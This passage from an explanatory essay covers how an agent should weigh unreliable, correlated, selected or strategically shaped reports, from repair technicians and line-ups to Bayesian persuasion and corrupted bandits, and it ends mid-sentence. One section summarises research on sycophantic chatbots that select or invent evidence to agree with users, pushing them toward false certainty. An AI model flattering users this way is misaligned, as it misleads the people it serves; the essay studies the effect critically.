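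If the island also has knaves, who always answer incorrectly, a knave will say that he is a knight too. If the three types are equally likely at first, a yes lowers the probability of a fool from one third to one fifth and raises the other two to two fifths each. Carol now knows more about the islander, but his expected reliability is still one half, so she should give his next answer no more weight than before. Keith DeRose, defending Descartes, suggested that a faculty's verdict in its own favour has some value because it could have gone the other way. Barnett uses a case like this to object that a systematically deceptive faculty would return the same verdict.

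The technician's company could add a second question to its message, asking whether the first answer was honest. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, her unreliable customers press yes 94% of the time. If they do so independently for each question, an honest customer is only 1.06 times as likely as an unreliable one to answer yes to the second. That yes alone would raise her trust from 15% to 15.8%.

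## When all the reports agree

An agent that learns little by asking a reporter whether it is reliable can instead ask several reporters about the same outcome. If they all say that the action succeeded, it seems unlikely that they are all mistaken, unless they could all be wrong for the same reason.

### Independent errors

Suppose success and failure are equally likely at first, and each reporter says yes after 90% of successes and 30% of failures. A yes is three times as likely after a success as after a failure, so one yes raises the agent's belief in success to 75%. Three yeses multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which makes success 96% likely.

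Multiplying in this way is correct only if the reporters are conditionally independent given the outcome, which Hui and Walter's method also requires. In symbols, this means that for two reporters

P(both say yes | success) = P(first says yes | success) × P(second says yes | success),

and the same must hold after a failure and for the other combinations of answers.

Reporters can fail this condition even if they don't influence one another, like the three people in one house who all go by the same green light. A shared fear can have the same effect. If three employees tell the truth except when their manager is in the room, and he is there 30% of the time, all three will approve a failed job with probability 0.3, rather than the 0.027 expected if their errors were independent.

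Often the common cause is only partial. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, studied reporters who answer separately but share a background, such as training at the same poor school. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which they used, suppose a claim is 30% likely to be true and each reporter is 50% likely to be reliable and otherwise answers by coin toss. One yes lowers trust in the first reporter from 50% to 38%, because the claim was improbable. A yes from a second, independent reporter raises trust in the first to 53%. Participants' trust also fell and then rose, and it fell again when they learned that the reporters shared a background, as the model predicts.

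### When another yes lowers belief

Now add a 1% chance, the same after success and failure, that some common cause makes every reporter say yes whatever happened. Otherwise the reporters are independent, with s and f still 0.9 and 0.3. After n reports, all favourable, the probability of success is

(0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.02).

In an example with 10,000 successes and 10,000 failures, 100 of each have reporters who always say yes. The table shows how many cases would produce only yeses.

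| Yeses in a row | Successes, independent reporters | Failures, independent reporters | Successes, always yes | Failures, always yes | Belief in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,910 | 2,970 | 100 | 100 | 74.6% |
| 3 | 7,217 | 267 | 100 | 100 | 95.2% |
| 6 | 5,261 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| 20 | 1,204 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 51 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 60% |

The first few yeses rule out failures much faster than successes, because independent reporters seldom all miss a failure. By the sixth yes, only 7 of the failures with independent reporters remain. The 100 failures where the reporters would say yes anyway also remain, however many yeses come in.

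But each further yes still eliminates a tenth of the successes with independent reporters, because such a reporter misses one success in ten. After 50 yeses, 51 of these successes are left. In the other 200 cases, the reporters always say yes, and half of those cases are failures.

A seventh yes in a row is already evidence that the action failed. After six yeses, the next reporter will say yes with probability 90% if the action succeeded and 95% if it failed. The probability is higher for failures because nearly all failures that produce six yeses are ones where every reporter says yes.

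A single no would restore the agent's confidence by ruling out the common cause. After 19 yeses and one no, the chance of failure is about 1 in 166 million, compared with 7% after 20 yeses.

Belief falls only because independent reporters sometimes miss a success. If s were 1, they would praise every successful action, and belief would level off at 99% instead.

### Pots, line-ups and prime numbers

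The example simplifies a model from *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016), which calls the common cause a hidden failure state and introduces it with an imaginary Roman pot dug up in Britain. A test for a trace element is positive for 70% of pots made in Britain and 30% of those made in Italy. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the two origins start out equally likely, the probability that the pot is British peaks at 95% after five positive tests, then falls towards 50% with further positive tests.

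If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, belief would instead settle at 80%. If the test still distinguished slightly between contaminated pots from the two countries, belief would fall for a while and then rise towards certainty.

For police line-ups, Gunn and colleagues take error rates from an experiment with simulated crimes. Witnesses pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time, assuming that mistaken witnesses choose at random among six people. In a biased line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three unanimous identifications. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

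A blog post with a similar title, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the paper has no data from real line-ups and probably relies on an independence assumption. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. For example, the model assumes that bias affects every witness or none, but Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that in real procedures it may affect only some.

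The post also calls it incredible that many agreeing witnesses could be no better than a random guess. But the 50% comes from the assumed prior, because a long enough run of identifications in this model returns belief to where it started. With a prior of 80%, it would return to 80%. One reader of the post adds that a suspect's striking feature can mislead every witness in the same way, even if the police do nothing wrong.

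Gunn and colleagues also discuss a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, that a defendant went free if all 23 judges found him guilty. They use error rates estimated for modern juries and suppose that in a biased trial each judge votes guilty 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is 59% after a unanimous vote and 99% after a vote of 20 to 3. Another reader of the blog post disputes the history and argues that the Talmud passage means only that a case should stay open to new evidence.

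In the paper's cryptographic case, confidence levels off instead of falling. The Rabin-Miller test checks whether a number is prime. It accepts every prime, and each round rejects a composite number with probability at least 3/4, so the chance of wrongly accepting a composite after k rounds is at most 4⁻ᵏ. In theory, 64 rounds bring this down to 2⁻¹²⁸, a standard target. But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program and make it accept composites. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month in ordinary memory. After about 21 rounds, that is the larger risk, and more rounds hardly reduce the total, which stays more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Error-correcting memory reduces it by correcting bit flips, which affect all the rounds.

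### Varied and repeated evidence

It seems to follow that an agent should prefer reporters with different weaknesses, but the general claim, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, has exceptions. In one version of the thesis, more varied evidence for a hypothesis confirms it more strongly, other things being equal (Landes 2020, *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*). Philosophers once treated this as a truism, but *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, gives counterexamples.

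They compared two favourable reports from one source with one favourable report from each of two independent sources. As before, r is the probability that a source is perfectly reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable source says yes. Let r be 0.2 and a be 0.1. Two yeses from the same source multiply the odds of success by

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 26,

while one yes from each of two sources multiplies them by

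((0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1))² = 12.25.

A source that reports at random and rarely gives a positive report would hardly ever give two. A second positive report from the same source therefore shows that the source is probably reliable, which makes the first report stronger evidence too. If the two reports come from different sources, each source has given only one, so the agent learns less about the reliability of either.

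Bovens and Hartmann show that two sources are better than one when (1 - a)(1 - r) is below one half, and worse when it is above. The product is always below one half if unreliable sources say yes at least half the time, as the technician's do. The thesis therefore holds in this model for an agent whose unreliable reporters mostly give good news. For example, if a is 0.6 and r is still 0.2, two sources multiply the odds by 2.0 and one source multiplies them by 1.7.

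The philosopher François Claveau objected that unreliable instruments are more often biased toward one answer than random. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), he modelled them as systematically biased, so that each always gives a positive result or always gives a negative one. In this model, asking the same source again adds nothing, and two fully independent sources always provide more confirmation than one source does.

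But evidence can also vary in what it is about. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separate independence of the sources from independence of the things they report on, which they call testable consequences of the hypothesis. In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at even odds. Each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% if it is false. A source is reliable with probability 0.75, and an unreliable one has a 33% chance of being stuck on yes. One favourable report raises belief in the hypothesis to 79%. The effect of a second depends on where it comes from:

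| Second favourable report | Same consequence | Different consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 79% | 67% |
| Independent source | 94% | 93% |

When the same source says yes about a different consequence, the agent's belief in the hypothesis falls. That consequence was fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so the agent's probability that the source says yes to everything rises from 39% to 67%. With an independent source, the choice of consequence hardly matters in this example. Claveau and Grenier prove that testing a different consequence can be worse only if P(consequence | hypothesis true) is lower than P(no consequence | hypothesis false). They conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

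Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, argue that the value of consistent results depends on how one models unreliability. In their model, reliable sources sometimes err, and unreliable ones say yes more often than reliable ones do, whether the hypothesis is true or false. Two sources then confirm the hypothesis more strongly than one does exactly when a yes from a reliable source has a higher likelihood ratio than a yes from an unreliable one. An agent would normally expect this condition to hold for a source it calls reliable.

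Claveau found further exceptions when sources become independent by degrees. Landes shows that some intermediate steps on Claveau's scale imply negative probabilities, and that Claveau's exceptions disappear on a simpler scale. His proof covers only two reports, and the earlier counterexamples still stand.

### What unbroken praise shows

An agent that hears only praise might infer that the praise carries no information, or that its action failed. Evidence that the praise carries no information is often not evidence that the action failed.

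A run of yeses is probably empty praise once it is more likely to have come from reporters who always say yes than from independent ones. In the worked example, this happens at the 38th yes. It would happen sooner if independent reporters missed more successes, and never if they missed none.

An agent that concludes that its reports are uninformative should go back to what it would have believed without them, which may be quite favourable. Suppose an agent knows from other evidence that 90% of its actions succeed. It then receives one report on each of 100 different actions, all favourable and all from the same reporter. Beforehand, it gave the reporter a 99% chance of being perfectly accurate and a 1% chance of always reporting success. An accurate reporter would give 100 favourable reports only if every action had succeeded, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. The agent should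 therefore now be 99.7% sure that the reporter always reports success. Each action still has about a 90% chance of having succeeded.

If the technician found out that her customers always press yes, she would be right to think that most of her resets had failed, but only because the known success rate is 20%.

A run of praise is evidence of failure only if it is more probable after a failure than after a success. This could happen if people with a motive to hide a failure all report success when one occurs. In the worked example, suppose that four fifths of the cases where everyone says yes regardless of the outcome are failures. Such cases then make up 1.6% of failures and 0.4% of successes. The first five yeses still raise the probability of success to 97%. From the 42nd yes onwards, the action is more likely than not to have failed, and with enough praise the probability of success falls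 to 20%.

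## Reports that are selected or shaped to please

People who want to hide a failure can say nothing instead of calling it a success. Suppose every answer the technician gets is true, but customers answer after 90% of successful resets and only 30% of failed ones. If 20 out of 100 resets work, she hears about 18 successes and 24 failures. Her apparent success rate is 18 / 42, or 43%, more than double the true rate of 20%.

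### Updating on silence

The other 58 customers never reply, and 56 of them have broken lines. Silence is evidence, just as a report is. It follows 10% of cures and 70% of failures, a likelihood ratio of 1/7, so it lowers the technician's estimate of the probability of a cure from 20% to 3.4%.

To use this, she has to count her resets as well as the replies. She then needs only one of the two reply rates. If she knows that 90% of customers whose lines were fixed reply, she can work out that 18 reported successes mean about 20 real ones. If she knows neither rate, Manski's method puts her success rate between 18% and 76%.

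Silence and false answers can occur together. Suppose the reply rates stay the same, but the customers who do reply misreport as often as in the running example. Per 100 calls, she can expect:

| | Yes | No | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Failure | 19.2 | 4.8 | 56 |
| Chance of a cure | 47% | 16% | 3% |

Silence is now stronger evidence of failure than an explicit no, because a customer who presses no has at least replied, and customers whose lines were fixed reply three times as often as the others. For the same reason, the chance that a line was fixed after a yes is now higher than the 23% it was when everybody answered.

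Silence can also be evidence of success. If the technician heard from customers only through a complaints line, and 30% of those with cured lines and 90% of those with broken ones contacted it, a customer's silence would raise her belief in a cure to 64%. If both groups were equally likely to make contact, silence would not change her belief.

### Why a sceptic might hear the bad news anyway

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a reporter may be unable to hide unfavorable information. Suppose five repair firms have certified records showing that 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their repairs worked. Each firm can show or withhold its record but can't alter it, and each wants customers to think as highly of it as possible.

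If all five withheld their records, a customer would expect the average, 60%, from any of them. The firms at 80% and 100% would then do better to show theirs. That leaves three firms with an average of 40%, so the firm at 60% shows its record too. The last two average 30%, so the firm at 40% does the same. Only the worst firm still withholds its record, and customers who have followed the reasoning take a missing record to mean 20%.

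The argument holds only if customers are sure that the firm has a record, and if disclosure is free and impossible to fake. If customers aren't sure, a firm with a bad record can stay silent and pass for one with no record. Suppose a reporter wants the technician to believe in a cure and can prove one if he knows about it, but there is a 30% chance that he never found out how the reset went. He stays silent after every failure and after 30% of successes. If 20% of resets succeed, the chance of a cure when he is silent is 7%, whereas it would be zero if he always knew the outcome.

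Customers must also be sceptical enough of silence. If they assumed that a silent firm was at 45%, the firms at 20% and 40% would both stay silent, and customers would overrate them by 15 points on average.

### Receivers who take silence too lightly

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld. Withholding bad news therefore benefited senders, which is roughly why the repair firms would withhold it too.

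An agent judging its own success is unlikely to get that feedback, since it would have to learn what the people who didn't report knew. Feedback also doesn't always help. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied a source that selects what to show based on what its audience already thinks, and found that people kept ignoring the selection after being shown the right answers.

In Enke's experiment, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it before starting.

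In one task, someone who started with a 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, so they average 70 in expectation, and the correct estimate is

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

A control group of 38 people saw the same numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one. Their median estimate was 110. The 74 people who had to infer the missing numbers gave a median estimate of 120, halfway between the control group's median and the average of the numbers they saw.

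Enke scores each estimate from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for complete neglect of the missing numbers. Across eight tasks, having to infer the missing numbers raised people's scores by 0.4 to 0.6. About half of the participants answered in an identifiable, stable way, and 87% of those either got the answers exactly right or neglected the missing numbers entirely, so the average describes few of them. Doing six tasks beforehand with feedback on the true answer made no difference.

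Several further treatments suggest that most people who neglected the missing numbers never thought of them, as opposed to thinking of them and getting the correction wrong:

- When the source chose which numbers to show at random, no correction for selection was necessary, but about as many people still averaged only what they could see.
- When the arithmetic became simpler and the missing numbers stayed just as easy to infer, neglect fell by 0.2 to 0.3.
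- A reminder on the screen about the numbers that participants couldn't see cut neglect by about half.

The last result suggests a simple remedy for the technician. She could give every reset a line in her file and write "no reply" when no answer came, so that the 58 missing answers take up more room than the 42 she received.

Selection can also come from other people's choices. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This may be because sophisticated investors turn down more bad projects, which makes investing look safer to anyone who sees only the projects that went ahead.

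### Subordinates who report what the superior believes

Enke's source followed a fixed rule, but a person may have a reason to find out what the audience thinks and repeat it. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* how a firm can give its employees this reason by trying to make them work harder.

*Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, sums up the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can make an estimate that is more accurate the harder he works, and the boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can only reward him for coming close to her own estimate. Any agent who never sees outcomes and has to reward others for reports about them is in the same position.

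A version with two outcomes shows the problem. Suppose a repair is equally likely to have worked or failed. The manager's impression is right 70% of the time, an inspector who visits the house is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The inspector earns a bonus when his report agrees with the manager's impression.

If he has no idea what she thinks, the scheme works well. An honest report after a visit agrees with her 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, while a guess agrees only half the time, so he has a reason to visit the house and tell the truth. But if he knows her impression, he can repeat it without visiting and earn the bonus every time. Even a hint about her opinion is a better guide to the bonus than his own inspection if the hint is right more than 66% of the time.

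The manager then pays for reports that contain only her own view. Her judgements are right 70% of the time instead of 90%, and she may not notice, because the inspector seems to keep confirming them. If she treats his agreement as a real inspection result, she will be about 95% sure when she should be 70% sure. More inspectors given the same hint would only add to the shared error.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep employees honest, even though employees then have less reason to work. The pressure to conform to the boss's opinion also tends to concentrate decisions at the top. In the two-outcome version of the model, hiding that opinion until the report is in would remove the problem, but employees who have worked for the same boss for years can often guess what the boss thinks.

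### The prosecutor and the judge

A biased reporter can influence an agent without saying anything false, even if the agent fully understands the reporter. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* explains this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and values both equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly to the judge, who knows how he investigated.

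With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. An incriminating result makes guilt 50% likely, so the judge convicts all 60, though she knows that only 30 are guilty. If she might acquit at exactly 50%, the prosecutor can make the investigation slightly more accurate and still get almost as many convictions.

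In this section's terms, the prosecutor has chosen a hit rate of 1 and the highest false-favourable rate that still changes the judge's decision. If the prior is p and the agent acts at a belief of t or more, that rate is

f = p(1 - t) / ((1 - p)t) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5) = 3/7.

The judge isn't deceived. She thinks 60 of the defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and the other 40 are certainly innocent, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor gains because she switches from acquittal to conviction at 50%, so he brings as many defendants as he can up to that point and leaves the rest at zero. She decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation therefore doesn't help her, though it doesn't harm her either, as Good's theorem requires.

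The technician with the new router model was in the same position. She started with a 0.3 probability that the reset always cures the fault, and needed at least 0.5 to choose it over posting a part. A company that sold the reset could design a customer survey with s = 1 and f = 3/7 and tell her both figures. She would then repeat the reset 60% of the time and average 0.50 cures per line, the same as without the survey. With accurate reports she would average 0.65. Knowing a reporter's error rates protects her from false beliefs, but someone with a different aim may have chosen those rates.

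### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Unlike the prosecutor, who wants a particular decision, a flatterer supports whatever opinion it hears. Language models trained on users' ratings tend to do this because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it could make a perfectly rational user nearly certain of something false. The 2026 paper was a response to reports of people who had come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One project had documented almost 300 such cases.

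Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round of conversation:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that the claim is true, she says so with probability 0.7 and says the opposite otherwise.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5 if it is true and 2/5 if it is false.
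3. The chatbot gives the user one piece of evidence. With probability π it chooses whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two real pieces at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The claim is true, and the user starts out 50% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user at any point became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

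In the basic version, she is "naive" and assumes that the chatbot always picks its evidence at random. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, and she becomes 99% certain of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more replies against the claim than for it. Her belief follows a random walk, and the paper's parameters determine its chance of ever reaching this point. The middle column applies to a chatbot that can invent evidence, and the last column to one that can only select from real evidence.

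| Replies chosen to please (π) | May invent evidence | Real evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 15% |

These figures assume a conversation of unlimited length, so the smaller ones would be slightly lower if it stopped after 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues report the same 50% for a completely sycophantic chatbot. Such a chatbot gives the user no information about the world, and she ends up convinced of whichever opinion she happens to express early on. They also found that false certainty was significantly more common at every level of sycophancy above zero, even 10%, than with an impartial chatbot. As a rough guide to real systems, they cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% sycophancy across several leading models.

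The harm comes mostly from the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies. At the start, the evidence favours the truth on average unless every reply is sycophantic. But when half the replies are sycophantic, a user who is more than 60% sure of the falsehood states it so often that the next reply is more likely to support it than to contradict it. Two misleading replies at the start are enough to push her past 60%. To isolate the loop, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of her opinion. When half its replies are invented, her chance of ever becoming certain of the falsehood is at most 9%, compared with 31% when half are sycophantic.

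Restricting the chatbot to real evidence helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. When the user doubts the claim, which is true, a sycophantic chatbot can support her doubt if either of its two pieces of evidence points against the claim, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would give her such evidence 40% of the time. Each fact she hears is correct, but she makes the same mistake as Enke's participants by ignoring the facts she didn't hear.

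### Users who have been warned

A person who knows about sycophancy should do better. Chandra and colleagues modelled an "informed" user who knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but doesn't know the value of π. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then updates her estimate of π along with her belief in the claim. If the replies agree with her too often, she concludes that the chatbot is sycophantic and discounts them.

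On average this works. Informed users estimated π fairly well, and those with very sycophantic chatbots mostly stayed close to 50% on the claim itself. Informed users became falsely certain far less often than naive users at every level of sycophancy. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, they still became falsely certain significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The rate of false certainty fell again from 0.6 upwards, because extreme flattery is easy to detect. When the chatbot could use only real evidence, the rate was significantly raised from 0.2 upwards, and informed users did worse than with a chatbot that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting true facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing false ones.

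The effect has to be small, which limits how worrying it is. The support a whole conversation gives to the falsehood is its probability if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. When the claim is true, this ratio averages 1 for a user with a correct model, so it can reach 99, the level at which she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, in at most 1 in 99 conversations. This limit is an average over all the values of π she considered possible. Some chatbots can exceed it, but only if others stay below it.

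Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user with Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, and the two are also alike in being right on average. They point out that even a very slight increase matters when a billion people use chatbots, because 0.1% of them is a million people. That's a fair argument about public health, but for a single agent, the simulations give more reason for optimism about warnings than the paper's title suggests, at least if the agent can work out what a flatterer would say. A person who has only read that chatbots flatter is probably somewhere between the two simulated users.

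A follow-up, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), replaces the conversation with an equation for how belief changes over time. The strength of the feedback is how much the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys it. In the symmetric case, beliefs split towards two extremes once this product exceeds a threshold set by the user's tendency to drift back to doubt. The naive user's random walk has a similar threshold. If more than a sixth of the replies are sycophantic inventions, further conversation tends to strengthen a near-certain belief in the falsehood, and below a sixth it tends to weaken that belief.

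The model is less informative about informed users, because Ghosh and colleagues represent them by setting the second number close to zero, which assumes that the warning works. But the researchers also suggest a useful test. An undecided user can start several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in others. If the chatbot supplies evidence for whichever side the user leans towards, it may be sycophantic. Unlike Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, this test can produce evidence against the source.

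### When the report is about the agent's own work

Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to subordinates who agree with their superiors. Applying it to an agent's reports on its own actions would also require changes. The user in their model asks about one fixed fact, so correct replies in every round bear on the same question. The technician's outcomes differ from call to call, and only the success rate stays the same. The user also starts out neutral, while someone judging her own work may well begin with a favourable opinion, which a flatterer would reinforce from the first reply.

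The largest difference is that the technician's customers don't normally know what she believes. Their false-favourable rate is high, but it is the same whether she is confident or doubtful, so it can't amplify her opinion. That changes if she lets her opinion show. Suppose she ends two thirds of her calls with "that should be working now" and the rest with "I'm not sure that worked", and customers with broken lines press yes 90% of the time after the first remark and 60% after the second. The overall rate is still 80%, but a yes now multiplies the odds of a cure by only 1.06 when she sounded confident, and by 1.58 when she sounded doubtful. If she uses the average figure of 1.19 for both, she will give too much weight to a yes after the confident remark and too little to a yes after the doubtful one. She can avoid this by noting what she said on each call, or by keeping her opinion to herself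 until the customer has answered.

The simulated user's opinions also affect only what the chatbot tells her about the world, whereas the technician's beliefs determine which remedy she tries on the next caller, and therefore which outcomes can be reported.

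## Choosing between actions on false reports

The technician can misjudge how well her remedies work and still pick the right one. New routers cure 60% of lines, and resets cure 20%. When customers misreported both remedies at the same rates, routers still had the higher reported success rate, 89% against 83%. Even if she took these figures at face value, she would send routers and have no regret from then on.

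### When reports keep the true order

If two actions have success rates p₁ and p₂ and share the same s and f, the difference between their favourable shares is

q₂ - q₁ = (s - f)(p₂ - p₁).

The false-favourable rate adds the same amount to both shares, so it cancels out when they are compared. As long as s exceeds f, the action that succeeds more often also gets a larger share of favourable reports, and this holds for any number of actions. The technician can rank remedies this way without knowing s or f, provided that both are the same for every remedy and that customers say yes more often after a cure than after a failure. If f exceeded s, the ranking would be reversed.

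She does need more customers, because the gap between the remedies is much smaller in the reports than in the outcomes. If she tries each remedy equally often and wants the difference to reach two standard errors, she needs about 10 customers per remedy when she can see the outcomes and about 266 when she has only their reports, roughly 27 times as many. The smaller gap alone would require 44 times as many, but the reported shares of 83% and 89% vary less from sample to sample than the actual rates of 20% and 60%.

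The order can change once the error rates depend on the action. Let action 2 be the better one, by Δ = p₂ - p₁. The reports put action 1 first when

p₁(s₁ - s₂) + (1 - p₁)(f₁ - f₂) > (s₂ - f₂)Δ.

The left side is the extra praise that action 1 gets because its reporters are more generous. The right side is the real difference between the actions, reduced by the errors of action 2's reporters. The difference between the false-favourable rates matters most when action 1 mostly fails, because most of its reports then follow failures. With s at 0.95 for both remedies and f at 0.80 for resets, the reset looks better once f for routers drops below 0.65. The next section follows an agent through a reversal of this kind.

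An action's share of favourable reports always lies between f, its share when the action fails, and s, its share when the action succeeds. If customers praised failed resets more often than successful routers, the reset would look better even if it never worked and the router always did.

### Known error rates that differ between actions

Error rates that differ between actions do much less harm if the agent knows them. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) studies bandit problems in which the agent never sees its rewards. For each action, the agent knows a function g that converts the true success rate x into g(x), the share of reports that are favourable.

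This problem has been studied with privacy in mind. A recommendation system needs data on what people like, but its users may want to hide their individual tastes. Survey researchers have a technique for this called randomised response, in which each person flips a coin in private to decide whether to answer truthfully. The designers of such a scheme choose the error rates, so they know them exactly. In the report's symbols, randomised response gives g(x) = f + (s - f)x, the technician's equation.

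If f is 0.65 for routers and 0.80 for resets, both remedies get 83% yeses. A technician who knows both functions can still tell the remedies apart, because 83% corresponds to a success rate of 20% for resets and 60% for routers. This works whenever g always rises or always falls, since each favourable share then corresponds to only one success rate. If g rises and then falls, a poor action can be impossible to distinguish from the best one.

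Gajane and colleagues prove a lower limit on regret. It applies to any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, the number of rounds, whatever the success rates are. In the long run, such an algorithm must have a regret of at least

ln n × Σₐ Δₐ / D(λₐ, gₐ(p*)),

where the sum covers every action except the best one. The terms are:

- p*, the success rate of the best action, and Δₐ, the amount by which action a falls short of it, which is what the agent forgoes each time it uses a;
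- λₐ, the favourable share that action a really produces;
- gₐ(p*), the share that action a would produce if it were as good as the best action;
- D(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 - x) ln((1 - x)/(1 - y)), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly reports with a favourable share of x rule out a share of y;
- ln n, which appears because the agent must keep returning to the apparently worse actions, less and less often, in case its early reports were misleading.

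So ln n / D is the number of times the agent has to try action a, and Δₐ is the loss from each try.

If both remedies have the same error rates, the technician has to distinguish the 83% of resets reported as cures from the 89% that would be reported if resets were as good as routers. D is then about 0.016, and her regret is about 25 × ln n cures, compared with about 1.2 × ln n if she saw the outcomes. Over 10,000 calls, that is roughly 230 lost cures instead of 11, although a long-run formula is only a rough guide at that length. If she used resets throughout, she would lose 4,000 cures.

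Gajane and colleagues give two algorithms that reach the limit. One calculates the highest success rate that each action's reports haven't yet ruled out, and picks the action for which it is highest. Its regret is at most the sum above plus a term of order √(ln n). The other adapts Thompson sampling, in which an agent chooses each action with the probability that it is the best. For every action it draws a plausible favourable share at random, converts it into a success rate and picks the highest. A simpler but looser bound for both allows

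2 ln n / (Δₐ(s - f)²)

for each inferior action, again plus a term of order √(ln n). Halving s - f therefore quadruples the main term, just as it quadrupled the number of reports needed to estimate a single success rate.

If every action has the same error rates, knowing them doesn't reduce the main term. gₐ(p*) is then the favourable share of the best action, and an ordinary bandit algorithm that counts each yes as a success needs the same number of tries to reject a. A technician who believed every yes would waste no more calls on resets in the long run than a colleague who corrected for s and f, though she would rate her own success much higher.

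### Errors chosen by an opponent

False reports may also follow no fixed rule. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) give as examples fake restaurant reviews and programs that search for a competitor's advert and never click on it. In their model, each round begins with a genuine result for every action. An opponent who knows the history and the agent's current probability of choosing each action can then alter these results. The agent picks an action and sees only that action's result, after any alteration. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the largest alteration in each round. With yes-or-no reports, C is the number of rounds in which the opponent falsifies at least one action's report.

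False reports can easily corrupt the choices of ordinary algorithms. One standard method tries the actions in rotation and permanently drops any whose average is clearly below another's. It does this after a number of tries proportional to ln n, so an opponent can get the best action dropped by falsifying only the early reports. The algorithm's regret from then on is proportional to n.

Lykouris and colleagues protect against this by running several copies of the method side by side. The algorithm uses each copy about half as often as the one before. A copy that acts in one round in 1,000 encounters only about a thousandth of the corruption, so it takes much longer to reach a verdict but is harder to fool. When a slow copy drops an action, all the faster copies drop it as well. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. With K actions, its expected regret against any fixed action is at most of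 the order of

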